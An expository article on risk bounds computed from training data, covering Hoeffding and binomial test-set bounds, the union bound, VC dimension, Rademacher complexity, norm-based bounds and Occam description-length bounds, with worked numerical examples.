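# Risk bounds computed from the training data, without a held-out test set

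## What a risk bound states, and the bound a held-out test gives

A risk bound is an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new data, together with a stated confidence that the limit is right. Most practitioners get one by setting aside some labelled data, training the model on the rest and counting its errors on the part they kept back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A second family of bounds uses all the data for training. The limit is then the model's error rate on those data plus a penalty for how freely the training procedure could fit the model to them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published founding results of this kind in 1971, and much of the research since then has tried to shrink the penalty.

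### Terms

An example is an input paired with its correct label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". A model is a function that returns a label for any input. A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures how bad it is. The simplest is the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In practice, some errors are often worse than others. Seldin's University of Copenhagen textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the case of a fire alarm, where a missed fire destroys a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for a call to the fire brigade. The bounds here use the zero–one loss unless stated otherwise.

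The risk of a model, written R, is the probability that it errs on a new example from the distribution that produced the training data. We cannot observe R because we don't know that distribution, but we can measure the training error, which is the fraction of training examples on which the learned model errs. N is the number of examples available, and n is the number on which a model's errors are counted.

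All of this assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and that knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the model. His example of predicting rain from air pressure and cloud cover meets it only roughly, though better when the days are far apart. The assumption fails badly in Seldin's example, where a model trained on Wall Street Journal articles is applied to tweets.

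A risk certificate is a number U, computed from the data, for which R ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ. The user picks δ, the allowed probability of failure, beforehand, and 5% is common. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) uses the term for a numerical limit computed after training, rather than a formula that shows only how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows.

The phrase "with probability 1 − δ" refers to the random draw of the data, not to a range of possible risks for the finished model, 95% of them below U. If 1,000 teams each collect their own sample from the same source, follow the same recipe and compute a certificate at δ = 0.05, then on average at most 50 of them will get a certificate below their own model's risk. No team can tell from its data whether it is one of the 50.

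If the model was fixed before the sample was drawn, R is a constant and only the observed error varies. Seldin therefore advises reading the inequality as a statement about the observed error: with probability at least 1 − δ, it does not fall below the risk by more than the margin. If the model was learned from the sample, R and U both vary from sample to sample, and the guarantee applies to the two jointly.

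### Why the training error misleads

If 1,000 models each guess yes or no on 100 examples by flipping a fair coin, every model has a risk of 50%. A single model makes about 50 errors, give or take five, and has a probability of about 0.0009 of making 34 or fewer. Among 1,000 models, roughly one will do that well. Choosing the model with the fewest errors will therefore typically give a training error of about 34%, even though that model's risk is 50%.

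Abu-Mostafa makes the same point with coins in his lecture slides at the California Institute of Technology. A fair coin tossed ten times lands heads every time in about one of a thousand attempts. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one lands heads every time is above 60%.

If a model is chosen without using the sample, its error on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Choosing a model for its fit to the sample introduces bias, because those examples are then no longer interchangeable with new ones. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is an extreme case. Each training example is its own closest neighbour, so the training error is zero on any data set where identical inputs always have the same label.

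### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Correcting the bias takes two tools. The first concerns a single fixed model. Let its losses on n i.i.d. examples lie between 0 and 1, and let r be their average. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 then gives, for every ε > 0,

P(R − r ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

To prove the bound, let Zᵢ be the loss on the i-th example and let λ > 0. Then R − r ≥ ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(R − Zᵢ)) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level t > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by t, so this event has probability at most exp(−λnε) times the mean of exp(λ Σ(R − Zᵢ)). Because the examples are independent, that mean is a product of n separate means, each at most exp(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). If the examples are dependent,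 the mean may not split into a product, so the proof no longer works and the bound can fail.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε turns the inequality into a certificate:

U = r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 12.2 percentage points. To bring it down to one point takes about 15,000 examples.

For the winning coin-flipper, the certificate is 34% + 12.2% = 46.2%, but the true risk is 50%, so the certificate is false. It is too low whenever the winner makes 37 errors or fewer, which happens in more than 99% of draws. Hoeffding's inequality allows each of the 1,000 models up to a 5% chance of having a true risk above its certificate, and choosing the model with the fewest errors favors the models for which this happens.

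The second tool, the union bound, deals with that. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related. If there are M models and each gets a failure probability of δ/M, then the chance that the certificate fails for any of them is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M models at once,

R ≤ r + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n).

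Since this bound covers every model on the list, it covers whichever one the procedure picks, by whatever rule. For 1,000 models the margin grows to 22.3 points, and the certificate for the winner becomes 56%, which is above the true risk of 50%. The bound is rather cautious, because a false certificate would need a model with 27 errors or fewer, which happens in about 0.2% of draws, well below the permitted 5%.

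The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so a million coin-flippers instead of a thousand would raise it from 22 points to 29. The logarithm can still grow too large for the bound to be useful. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, a sample of n of them, and a list of models that contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, 2 to the power 2n in all. Some model on the list fits the sample perfectly, but its risk is still at least 25%, because it can only guess about the students outside the sample. The formula gives a margin above 83 points, so the bound on this model's risk is true but higher than the 50% risk of a coin flip. A bound far above the true risk is called loose. A bound that reaches 100% is called vacuous, because it holds for any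 model.

### The bound from a held-out test

Holding data out removes the selection problem at the root. The model is fixed before anyone looks at the n test examples, so M = 1. Hoeffding's inequality would already give a certificate, but there is a sharper one, because for a fixed model the whole distribution of the error count is known. Each test example is a toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability R. The number of errors therefore follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k errors or fewer is the binomial tail

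Bin(n, k, R) = Σ C(n, j) Rʲ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n.

This tail shrinks as R grows, because a worse model is less likely to make few errors. So after counting k errors, we can use the largest risk that remains plausible as the bound. Langford defines this bound, U(k), as the largest p for which Bin(n, k, p) ≥ δ. If the risk were above U(k), the probability of k or fewer errors would be below δ. Langford traces the idea to the confidence intervals that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

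The certificate fails with probability at most δ. To see why, suppose the true risk is R. The certificate is too low exactly when the error count k satisfies Bin(n, k, R) < δ. Let k* be the largest such count. The certificate then fails exactly when there are k* errors or fewer, which has probability Bin(n, k*, R) < δ. If there is no such count, the certificate never fails for this R.

With no errors the tail is just (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest admissible p is 1 − δ^(1/n), slightly less than ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05 that is about 3/n. With errors there is no such simple formula, but a computer finds p by trial in an instant. Three cases at δ = 0.05, with Hoeffding's certificate alongside:

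| Errors on held-out examples | Test error | Binomial bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 7.1% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.9% |

In the last row, a model with a risk of 1.7% would make about 17 errors in 1,000 on average, and it would make 10 or fewer about 5% of the time. Any model with a higher risk would do so less often.

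Hoeffding's inequality is so much looser here because it allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which occurs at a risk of 50%. Error counts vary far less when the risk is near zero. In the middle of the range, Hoeffding's inequality and the binomial tail nearly agree. For 38 errors in 100, with a 5% failure probability on each side, Langford gets an interval from 0.30 to 0.47 with the binomial tail and from 0.26 to 0.50 with Hoeffding's inequality.

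He also used decision trees on a dozen or so public data sets to show the problems with the habit of reporting the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. Some of those intervals ran below 0 or above 1. When a tree made no test errors, the interval had zero width, even though a finite test can't prove that a model is perfect.

Langford calls the binomial bound "perfectly tight", with the qualifier "essentially". *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) explains that the proof uses the binomial tail itself, without approximating it. The qualifier matters a little because the number of errors is a whole number, so the bound's failure rate reaches δ at certain values of the risk and is lower in between. For example, a model with a risk of exactly 1% makes no errors on 300 test examples in 4.9% of draws, and in those draws its certificate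 of 0.99% is slightly too low. At a risk of 1.5%, the certificate again fails only when the model makes no errors, which now happens in 1.1% of draws.

Outside machine learning, the same inversion is used to check engineering models. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies it to the count of fresh samples that fall outside the set of states a system is supposed to stay in. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) applies it to simulated trials of a procedure for replacing a deployed model with an update. None of the 4,000 trials had a harmful outcome, and the paper reports an upper limit of 0.092% instead of zero. This is the no-error formula with δ = 0.025, half of 5%, because the interval is two-sided.

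Zhang and colleagues also specify that their 5% is the long-run failure rate of the whole procedure. It is not the probability that the bound is false for a particular model, or for the models that passed. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models on 300 fresh examples each, every model has a risk of 2%, and the laboratory publishes only the results with no errors. About two models will make no errors. Both will be certified as having a risk of at most 1%, and both certificates will be false, although the procedure fails for only about 0.2% of the models tested, far less than 5%.

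### What the held-out test costs

Examples held out for testing cannot be used to train the model. This matters mainly when data are scarce or the target is strict. Certifying a risk of 0.1% at δ = 0.05, for example, takes about 3,000 test examples with no errors. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had 35 to 37 examples per digit to certify that an update lost no more than 3 percentage points of accuracy on any digit. Hoeffding's margin for that many paired comparisons is about 41 points at δ = 0.05, so every proposed update failed, including those with good average accuracy, and the procedure kept the old model each time.

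Holding examples out of training can also make the learned rule much worse. Langford points out that for some combinations of problem and algorithm, training on the held-out examples as well would cut the risk from 50% to zero. For example, suppose the label is 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and the task is to find out which bits count. Each example is then a linear equation, and enough independent equations determine the rule exactly. With ten independent equations too few, 1,024 rules fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them is correct, and each of the others is wrong on exactly half of all possible inputs.

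Cross-validation divides the data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on the others and tests it on that part, then averages the results. It then trains a final model on all the data, so that model is never tested on held-out data. Seldin describes the standard procedure as a heuristic that has no theoretical guarantees but is robust in practice. In 2005, Langford knew of only weak general results for some variants.

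A test set is no longer held out once someone uses it to choose a model. Seldin gives the example of someone who tunes a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes its test error, tries a neural network, and keeps the network because its test error is lower. That test error is now a biased estimate, for the same reason as the coin-flipper's 34%. The remedy is also the same, which is to replace δ with δ/M. Ten errors in 1,000 test examples give an upper bound of 1.7% on the risk of a single model, and about 2.5% on the risk of the best of 100 models compared on the same test set.

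Skipping the correction can greatly increase the chance of releasing a harmful update. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate updates, each slightly worse than their rule allowed, and tested each on 2,048 observations at the 5% level. Releasing any candidate that passed meant releasing a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' scores were independent, which makes the uncorrected error rate higher than it would be for successive versions of one network, since those would tend to pass and fail together.

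Dividing by M works when the list of models is fixed before the test, but in many searches each new candidate depends on how the earlier ones scored. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies loops in which a language model keeps rewriting its own prompt and a validation score decides which version stays. It cites one such method whose accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on the reused examples than on a proper test.

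Their remedy is to let the search learn from the test set only whether each candidate was accepted. Over T rounds with at most k acceptances, there are at most (T + 1)ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Each sequence determines which candidates the search produces, so a union bound over the sequences covers them all. The resulting bound has k ln(T + 1) where the bound for a fixed list of M models has ln M. For 100 rounds and at most five acceptances, this term is about as large as for a fixed list of ten billion models.

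If the search sees the scores, the worst-case error after k rounds grows like √(k/n), compared with √(ln k/n) for a list fixed beforehand. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, in which contestants tune their entries for weeks against a public ranking and a separate test set, used once, determines the final result. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This suggests that contestants have good habits, but a certificate must include the correction because it has to hold without assuming such habits.

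The corrected bound for the coin-flippers points to the alternative. It certified a model on the very examples that selected it, with nothing held out, and paid ln M for the selection. Whether such certificates can be lower than those from a test set is a question that *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) put to experiment. Counting models will not do for a neural network, whose real-valued weights make M infinite, so the penalty has to measure in some other way how much the data could sway the choice. Four measures can take the place of the test set:

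- the capacity of the model class, which is a matter of how many different labellings of a sample its models can produce;
- the length of the model's description, in a code that one fixes before seeing the data;
- the distance from a prior, a set of weights over models fixed before seeing the data, to the posterior weights chosen after;
- the number of training examples that suffice to rebuild the model.

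## Bounds from the capacity of the whole model class

The union bound was valid for the best of 1,000 coin-flippers because it held for all 1,000 at once. A guarantee that holds for every model in a class at once is called uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N training examples, every model in the class has a risk within ε of its training error. The guarantee therefore applies to whichever model the training procedure chooses, and there is no need to analyse how it chooses.

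Uniform convergence also limits how much higher the risk of h, the model with the lowest training error, can be than the risk of h*, the model in the class with the lowest risk. The risk of h is at most its training error plus ε. That training error is no higher than the training error of h*, which is at most the risk of h* plus ε. So the risk of h exceeds the risk of h* by at most 2ε.

For a finite class of M models the margin is √(ln(M/δ) / (2N)). A linear classifier on 10 features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and outputs yes if the total is positive. With real-valued weights there are infinitely many such classifiers, so the formula gives no finite margin. If the ten weights and the constant are each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2³⁵² classifiers, and the margin is 35 percentage points at N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Using 64-bit numbers raises the margin to 50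 points although the classifiers are practically the same, and a useful measure of capacity should not depend on the number format.

### Counting labellings instead of models

A threshold model on a single number answers yes above some value t and no below it. There are infinitely many values of t, but the class of all such models can label N distinct inputs in only N + 1 ways. All thresholds between the same two neighbouring inputs have the same training error. Seldin explains that choosing among models that label the sample identically introduces no bias, because the choice cannot depend on the sample. The growth function m(N) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any N inputs. It is N + 1 for thresholds and 2ᴺ for the class of all functions.

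We cannot directly replace M with m(N), because the union bound needs a list that is fixed before the sample is drawn, and the labellings depend on the sample. Two models that agree on the sample can also have very different risks. To get around this, the proof uses a hypothetical second sample of N examples from the same source, often called a ghost sample.

Suppose that some model's risk exceeds its training error by at least ε. This model was chosen without using the second sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its error there. With probability at least one half, that error is no more than ε/2 below the model's risk, and therefore at least ε/2 above its training error. (This needs exp(−Nε²/2) ≤ 1/2. For smaller N the final bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially.) The probability that some model's risk exceeds its training error by at least ε is therefore at most twice the probability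 that some model's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2, an event that does not involve the unknown risk.

Now imagine drawing all 2N examples first and then splitting them at random into two halves, which gives the same distribution. Before the split the examples are fixed, and the class can label them in at most m(2N) ways. For any one labelling, the errors sit at fixed places among the 2N examples, and a random split puts enough of them into one half to cause a difference of ε/2 with probability at most exp(−Nε²/8). A union bound over the labellings then gives

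P(some model has R − r ≥ ε) ≤ 2 m(2N) exp(−Nε²/8).

This is useful only if m(2N) grows more slowly than the exponential shrinks.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of them. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Lines cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from the other two, but the dimension is still 3 because only one set of three needs to be shattered.

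*A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) proves that the VC dimension of linear classifiers on n features is n + 1. For 10 features it is 11, which equals the number of adjustable weights, including the constant.

A class's VC dimension need not equal its number of parameters. Burges describes a class, due to Levin and Denker, that has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. Each model labels an input x "yes" if sin(αx) is positive. To label the inputs 0.1 and 0.01 "no" and "yes", take α = 11π, so that sin(1.1π) is negative and sin(0.11π) is positive. The same method works for any labels on further inputs at 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, with ever larger α. Still, the class cannot label four equally spaced inputs "yes", "yes", "no", "yes".

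Once a class stops shattering, its growth function slows down sharply. Sauer's lemma, which Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis all proved independently in the early 1970s, bounds it:

m(N) ≤ C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d).

For the proof, let B(N, d) be the largest number of labellings of N points that shatter no d + 1 of them. If we remove the last point from such a set of labellings, at most B(N − 1, d) distinct labellings of the other N − 1 points remain. Some of these occurred twice in the original set, once with each label on the removed point. The ones that occurred twice cannot shatter any d points, because together with the removed point that would make d + 1 shattered points. So there are at most B(N − 1, d − 1) of them, and each adds one extra labelling to the original count. Adding the two bounds gives B(N, d) ≤ B(N − 1, d) + B(N − 1, d − 1), which is the recursion of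 Pascal's triangle, and the sum follows by induction.

For N ≥ d the sum is at most (eN/d)ᵈ, a polynomial in N. There are about 10⁶⁰² ways to label 2,000 points, but a class with VC dimension 11 can produce at most about 5 × 10²⁸ of them.

### The bound in numbers

Burges gives a version of the bound that he credits to Vapnik. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

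R ≤ r + √((d(ln(2N/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / N).

The term d(ln(2N/d) + 1) is the logarithm of (2eN/d)ᵈ, which is the limit from Sauer's lemma for two samples of N examples.

For the linear classifier on 10 features, d = 11. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term in the numerator is 11 × (5.20 + 1) = 68.2 and the second is ln 80 = 4.4. The margin is √(72.6 / 1,000) = 0.27, or 27 percentage points, so a classifier with a training error of 10% gets a certificate of 37%. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's margin at this sample size is 3.9 percentage points.

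The constants matter a great deal at this size. Seldin's proof, outlined above, halves ε twice, and his final formula uses a cruder bound on the growth function. That formula gives a margin of 0.84 for the same classifier.

Even with Vapnik's constants, the bound is useful only if the VC dimension d is small compared with N. At N = 1,000, a model with no training errors has a risk bound below 50% only if d is 53 or less. At d = 371, the margin added to the training error exceeds 100 percentage points. Burges found nearly the same ratio for 10,000 examples, with the margin exceeding 100 points once d/N is above 0.37.

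Neural networks are far beyond that point. An example is a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. This network can shatter any 2,000 distinct inputs. The inputs all differ along some direction, and one unit can switch on just before each input along it. Each unit affects only the inputs after its switching point, so its output weight can set the next input's score to any value without changing the earlier ones. The VC dimension is therefore at least twice N. Sauer's lemma no longer reduces the count, because m(2N) = 2²⁰⁰⁰, whose logarithm is 1,386. The margin is √(1,391 / 1,000) = 1.18, so the certificate is at least 118% even if the network makes no training errors. On 10 features, this network has only 24,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

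A model with a vacuous bound can still predict well. Burges notes that the nearest-neighbour rule often does, despite its infinite VC dimension. But a bound that holds for every distribution must also hold for the worst one. Seldin turns his student-ID example into a theorem: if the VC dimension is infinite, then for every sample size there is a distribution on which the largest gap between risk and training error in the class averages at least 25 percentage points.

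The bound can also be very loose when the VC dimension is finite. Burges tried to violate it with a "notebook classifier", which memorises the labels of the first m training examples and gives every other input the same answer. If half the labels are yes and half are no, with N = 1,000 and m = 100, the training error is about 45% and the risk is 50%. The bound allows a gap of up to 64 points between them, but the actual gap is about 5.

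### Sample complexity

The same formula can be solved for N. The sample complexity is the number of examples that guarantees a wanted margin ε at a wanted confidence 1 − δ. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents the theorem as a relation between four quantities (VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence) in which a lower VC dimension leaves room to improve the others. Setting the margin to ε gives

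N = (d(ln(2N/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / ε².

N appears on both sides, but only inside a logarithm on the right, so we can solve for it by a few rounds of substitution. The number of examples grows roughly in proportion to d, and a little faster than 1/ε². Higher confidence requires relatively few extra examples. With d = 11 and ε = 0.1, lowering δ from 5% to 0.01% raises N by only 7%.

If the model makes no training errors, fewer examples are enough. Catoni, in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, restates a second bound of Vapnik's, which tightens as the training error falls. At zero training error it reduces to

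R ≤ 4(d(ln(2N/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / N,

so the required N grows roughly like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For the linear classifier at δ = 0.05:

| Wanted margin | Examples needed, any training error | Examples needed, no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 9,770 | 3,450 |
| 5 points | 45,900 | 7,590 |
| 1 point | 1,530,000 | 45,900 |

For comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-point margin with about 15,000 examples when the model is fixed in advance. Part of the increase in examples is unavoidable, since Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that, in the worst case, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

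Vapnik's second bound is not always the better one. In an example that Catoni works out, with N = 1,000, d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 20%, it bounds the risk at 61.0%. In his later monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), Catoni lowers this to 42.1%, which he describes as about two thirds of Vapnik's bound. But the formula that Burges prints already gives 46.3% here, so the improvement over the best classical bound is about 4 percentage points rather than 19.

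In one of Catoni's refinements, the second sample can be any size because it is imaginary. Making it four times as large as the training sample, rather than the same size, lowers the bound on the error rate in the second sample from 51.0% to 48.7% in the same case.

### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends only on the model class, not on the data, and is defined by the worst possible arrangement of inputs. If eight of a linear classifier's ten features are constant in the data, the classifier is effectively a line in a plane, but the VC dimension of the class is still 11.

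Rademacher complexity uses the inputs that were actually drawn. Assign each training input xᵢ a random label σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the model h in the class, with outputs +1 and −1, that agrees best with these labels. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over all random labellings:

Rad = mean over σ of max over h of (1/N) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) describes Rademacher complexity as a measure of how well the class can fit a randomly labelled sample. Each sum equals 1 minus twice the model's error rate on the random labels. A single fixed model gets half of the random labels wrong on average, so its complexity is 0, and a class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. The 1,000 coin-flippers have a complexity of about 0.32 on 100 examples, because the best of them makes about 34 errors.

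With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

R ≤ r + Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

The proof again compares two samples. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample reverses the sign of the difference between their losses, so random swaps act like random labels. The factor 3 accounts for the error from two replacements: the proof replaces the largest gap with its mean, and the mean complexity over samples with the complexity on this sample. Both errors are likely to be small because changing a single example changes either quantity only slightly.

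The bound is computed from the training data. To estimate the Rademacher complexity, one draws random labels for the training inputs, finds the best fit and averages the results over many draws. The training labels enter the bound only through the training error r. If eight of ten features are constant, the complexity drops to that of a classifier on the other two. The complexity also reflects how similar the models are. For 1,000 models that give nearly the same answers, it is close to 0, whereas the union bound still counts all 1,000 separately.

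It has no such advantage for models that have nothing in common. The coin-flippers' certificate on 100 examples would be 34% + 32% + 41% = 107%, which is vacuous, while the union bound gave 56%.

Computing the Rademacher complexity is also hard because it requires the best possible fit to each random labelling, which an ordinary training run may not find. A worse fit would underestimate the complexity and could make the certificate false. Theorists therefore usually derive an upper limit on the complexity from quantities that are easy to measure, such as the size of the weights.

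### Norm and margin bounds

Counting labellings gives no useful bound for networks that can fit any labels, because the count is the same as for the set of all functions, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) point out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They instead use the scores that a network gives to each possible label, the highest of which determines its prediction. The margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. (This is different from the margin that a bound adds to the training error.) A margin bound counts a training example as an error unless its margin exceeds some threshold γ. Fitting random labels by a clear margin requires scores that change steeply between similar inputs, and small weights rule that out.

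Margin bounds are older than deep learning. For linear classifiers whose inputs lie within a ball of radius 1, Seldin shows that a margin of γ can replace the number of features in the bound. The largest set that the class can label in every way with that margin has at most about 1/γ² + 1 points, even with infinitely many features. With γ = 0.5 and N = 1,000, his bound adds 60 percentage points to the margin error. His bound without margins adds 84 percentage points for only 10 features. Both figures use his loose constants.

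For deep networks, Bartlett and colleagues derive a limit on the Rademacher complexity that depends mainly on four measured quantities:

- the margin γ on the training examples;
- the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input;
- the distance of each weight matrix from a reference matrix chosen beforehand, such as zero;
- the overall size of the training inputs.

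The bound multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers and divides by γ. The numbers of layers and units affect it directly only through logarithms and the sums and products over layers. But the product can be very large, since ten layers that each stretch inputs by up to a factor of 2 contribute a factor of 1,024.

Dividing the spectral norms by γ is essential. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), shows that an unnormalised margin bound is invalid. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, but it also multiplies that layer's spectral norm by ten, so the ratio of the norms to γ stays the same.

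Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare tasks rather than to produce a certificate. They used it to rescale the margins of an AlexNet, an image classifier with several layers. The rescaled margins were much larger on handwritten digits than on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, and they settled down during training although the weights kept growing. This suggests that the measure tracks task difficulty, but it does not make the bound small. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) objects that norm-based bounds are vacuous for networks with more weights than examples, and can even be higher for networks that predict better.

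A recent result weakens the first part of that objection for networks with one hidden layer. Training often moves the weights only a little from their random starting values, so the distance moved can be much smaller than the weights themselves. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) multiply the distance that each hidden unit's incoming weights have moved by the size of its outgoing weight, then add up the products. Earlier bounds multiplied the total distance by the total size of the outgoing weights. For a network with one output, that product is never smaller than the new measure and can be far larger. If only one of 262,144 hidden units has moved and all the outgoing weights are the same size, the new measure is 512 times smaller. A separate term accounts for the starting weights.

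They trained networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens, using 13,007 images. The largest network has about 268 million weights in its hidden layer. They report bounds below 1 even for highly overparameterised networks, both on this task and on telling photographs of airplanes from photographs of automobiles. Guessing between two labels has a risk of 50%, so a bound below 1 is a weak guarantee. They also prove that, for networks with one output, their limit on the Rademacher complexity is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible one. A much lower bound would therefore have to come from a smaller class of networks.

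One way to shrink the class is to include only the models that the training algorithm could plausibly return. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) lists several attempts, including a 2023 result by Sachs and colleagues for classes that depend on both the algorithm and the data. Even this may not be enough, because for some learning problems uniform convergence provably fails on the small set of models that the algorithm returns.

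## Bounds from short descriptions of the model

Capacity bounds add the same margin to the training error of every model in the class. If the class is rich enough to fit any labels, that margin is vacuous, even if training returns a simple model. The union bound, however, allows different margins for different models. The bound for the 1,000 coin-flippers assigned each model a failure probability of δ/1,000, but any split is valid if the shares add up to at most δ. A model with a larger share gets a smaller margin. One way to set the shares is to give larger ones to models with shorter descriptions.

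### The Occam bound

Before seeing any data, give each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights form a prior, although they need not express anyone's beliefs. Now allow the certificate of model h to fail with probability δP(h). Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the risk of h exceeds its training error by ε or more at exp(−2Nε²) at most. Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the margin for h. The chance that any certificate fails is at most the sum of all the shares δP(h), which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model at once,

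R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

With equal weights of 1/M, this is the earlier bound with ln M. Unequal weights also allow an infinite list of models, because infinitely many weights can add up to 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... do.

If a code gives each model its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, we can give a model h with a b-bit string the weight P(h) = 2^(−b). These weights add up to at most 1, because an endless sequence of fair coin flips begins with a given b-bit string with probability 2^(−b) and cannot begin with two of the strings. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then b ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

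Ordinary compressed files do not mark their own end, so the weight assigned to each model must also account for the length of its file. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) suggests equal weights for all lengths up to 2⁷² bits, which adds 72 bits to every description. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses a weight of about 1/b² for length b, which adds 2 ln b nats. For a 10,000-bit model, these add 50 and 18 nats to a term of 6,931 nats, so the difference hardly matters.

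Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth linked short descriptions to low risk in their 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*. They considered algorithms that always return a rule with no errors on the sample. The risk of such a rule falls towards zero as the sample grows, provided the length of the rule's description grows more slowly than the number of examples.

A held-out test with no errors bounds the risk by ln(1/δ)/n. The same formula covers a model with no training errors once δP(h) replaces δ and N replaces n:

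R ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

With N = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, and δ = 0.05, the two formulas give:

| Description length | Margin added to any training error | Bound on the risk with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 7.6 points | 1.2% |
| 10,000 bits | 24 points | 11.6% |
| 50,000 bits | 54 points | 58% |
| 1,000,000 bits | 240 points | vacuous |

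The same replacement in the binomial inversion gives a much better bound than the middle column when the training error is small but not zero. A 10,000-bit model that errs on 1% of the 60,000 examples gets a bound of about 14%, compared with 25% from Hoeffding's inequality.

Without the small δ term, the exact bound for a model with no training errors is 1 − 2^(−b/N), so it depends only on the number of bits per training example. With ten equally common labels, a plain list of the training labels takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per example, or about 199,000 bits for 60,000 examples. A model with a description that long gets a bound of 1 − 1/10 = 90%, which is the risk of guessing. The bound is therefore lower than the risk of guessing only if the description is shorter than a list of the training labels.

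### Why the code must come first

The proof divides δ among the models before the sample is drawn, so the code cannot depend on the sample. If it could, we could always describe the learned model with the single bit "0".

With the coin-flippers, ten bits are enough to number the 1,000 models in advance, and the certificate for the winner is again 56%, above its risk of 50%. If we instead give the winner a one-bit name after seeing the results, the margin drops from 22.3 points to 13.6, and a winner with 34 errors gets a certificate of 47.6%, below its risk. This one-bit certificate is false whenever the winner makes 36 errors or fewer, which happens in about 96% of draws.

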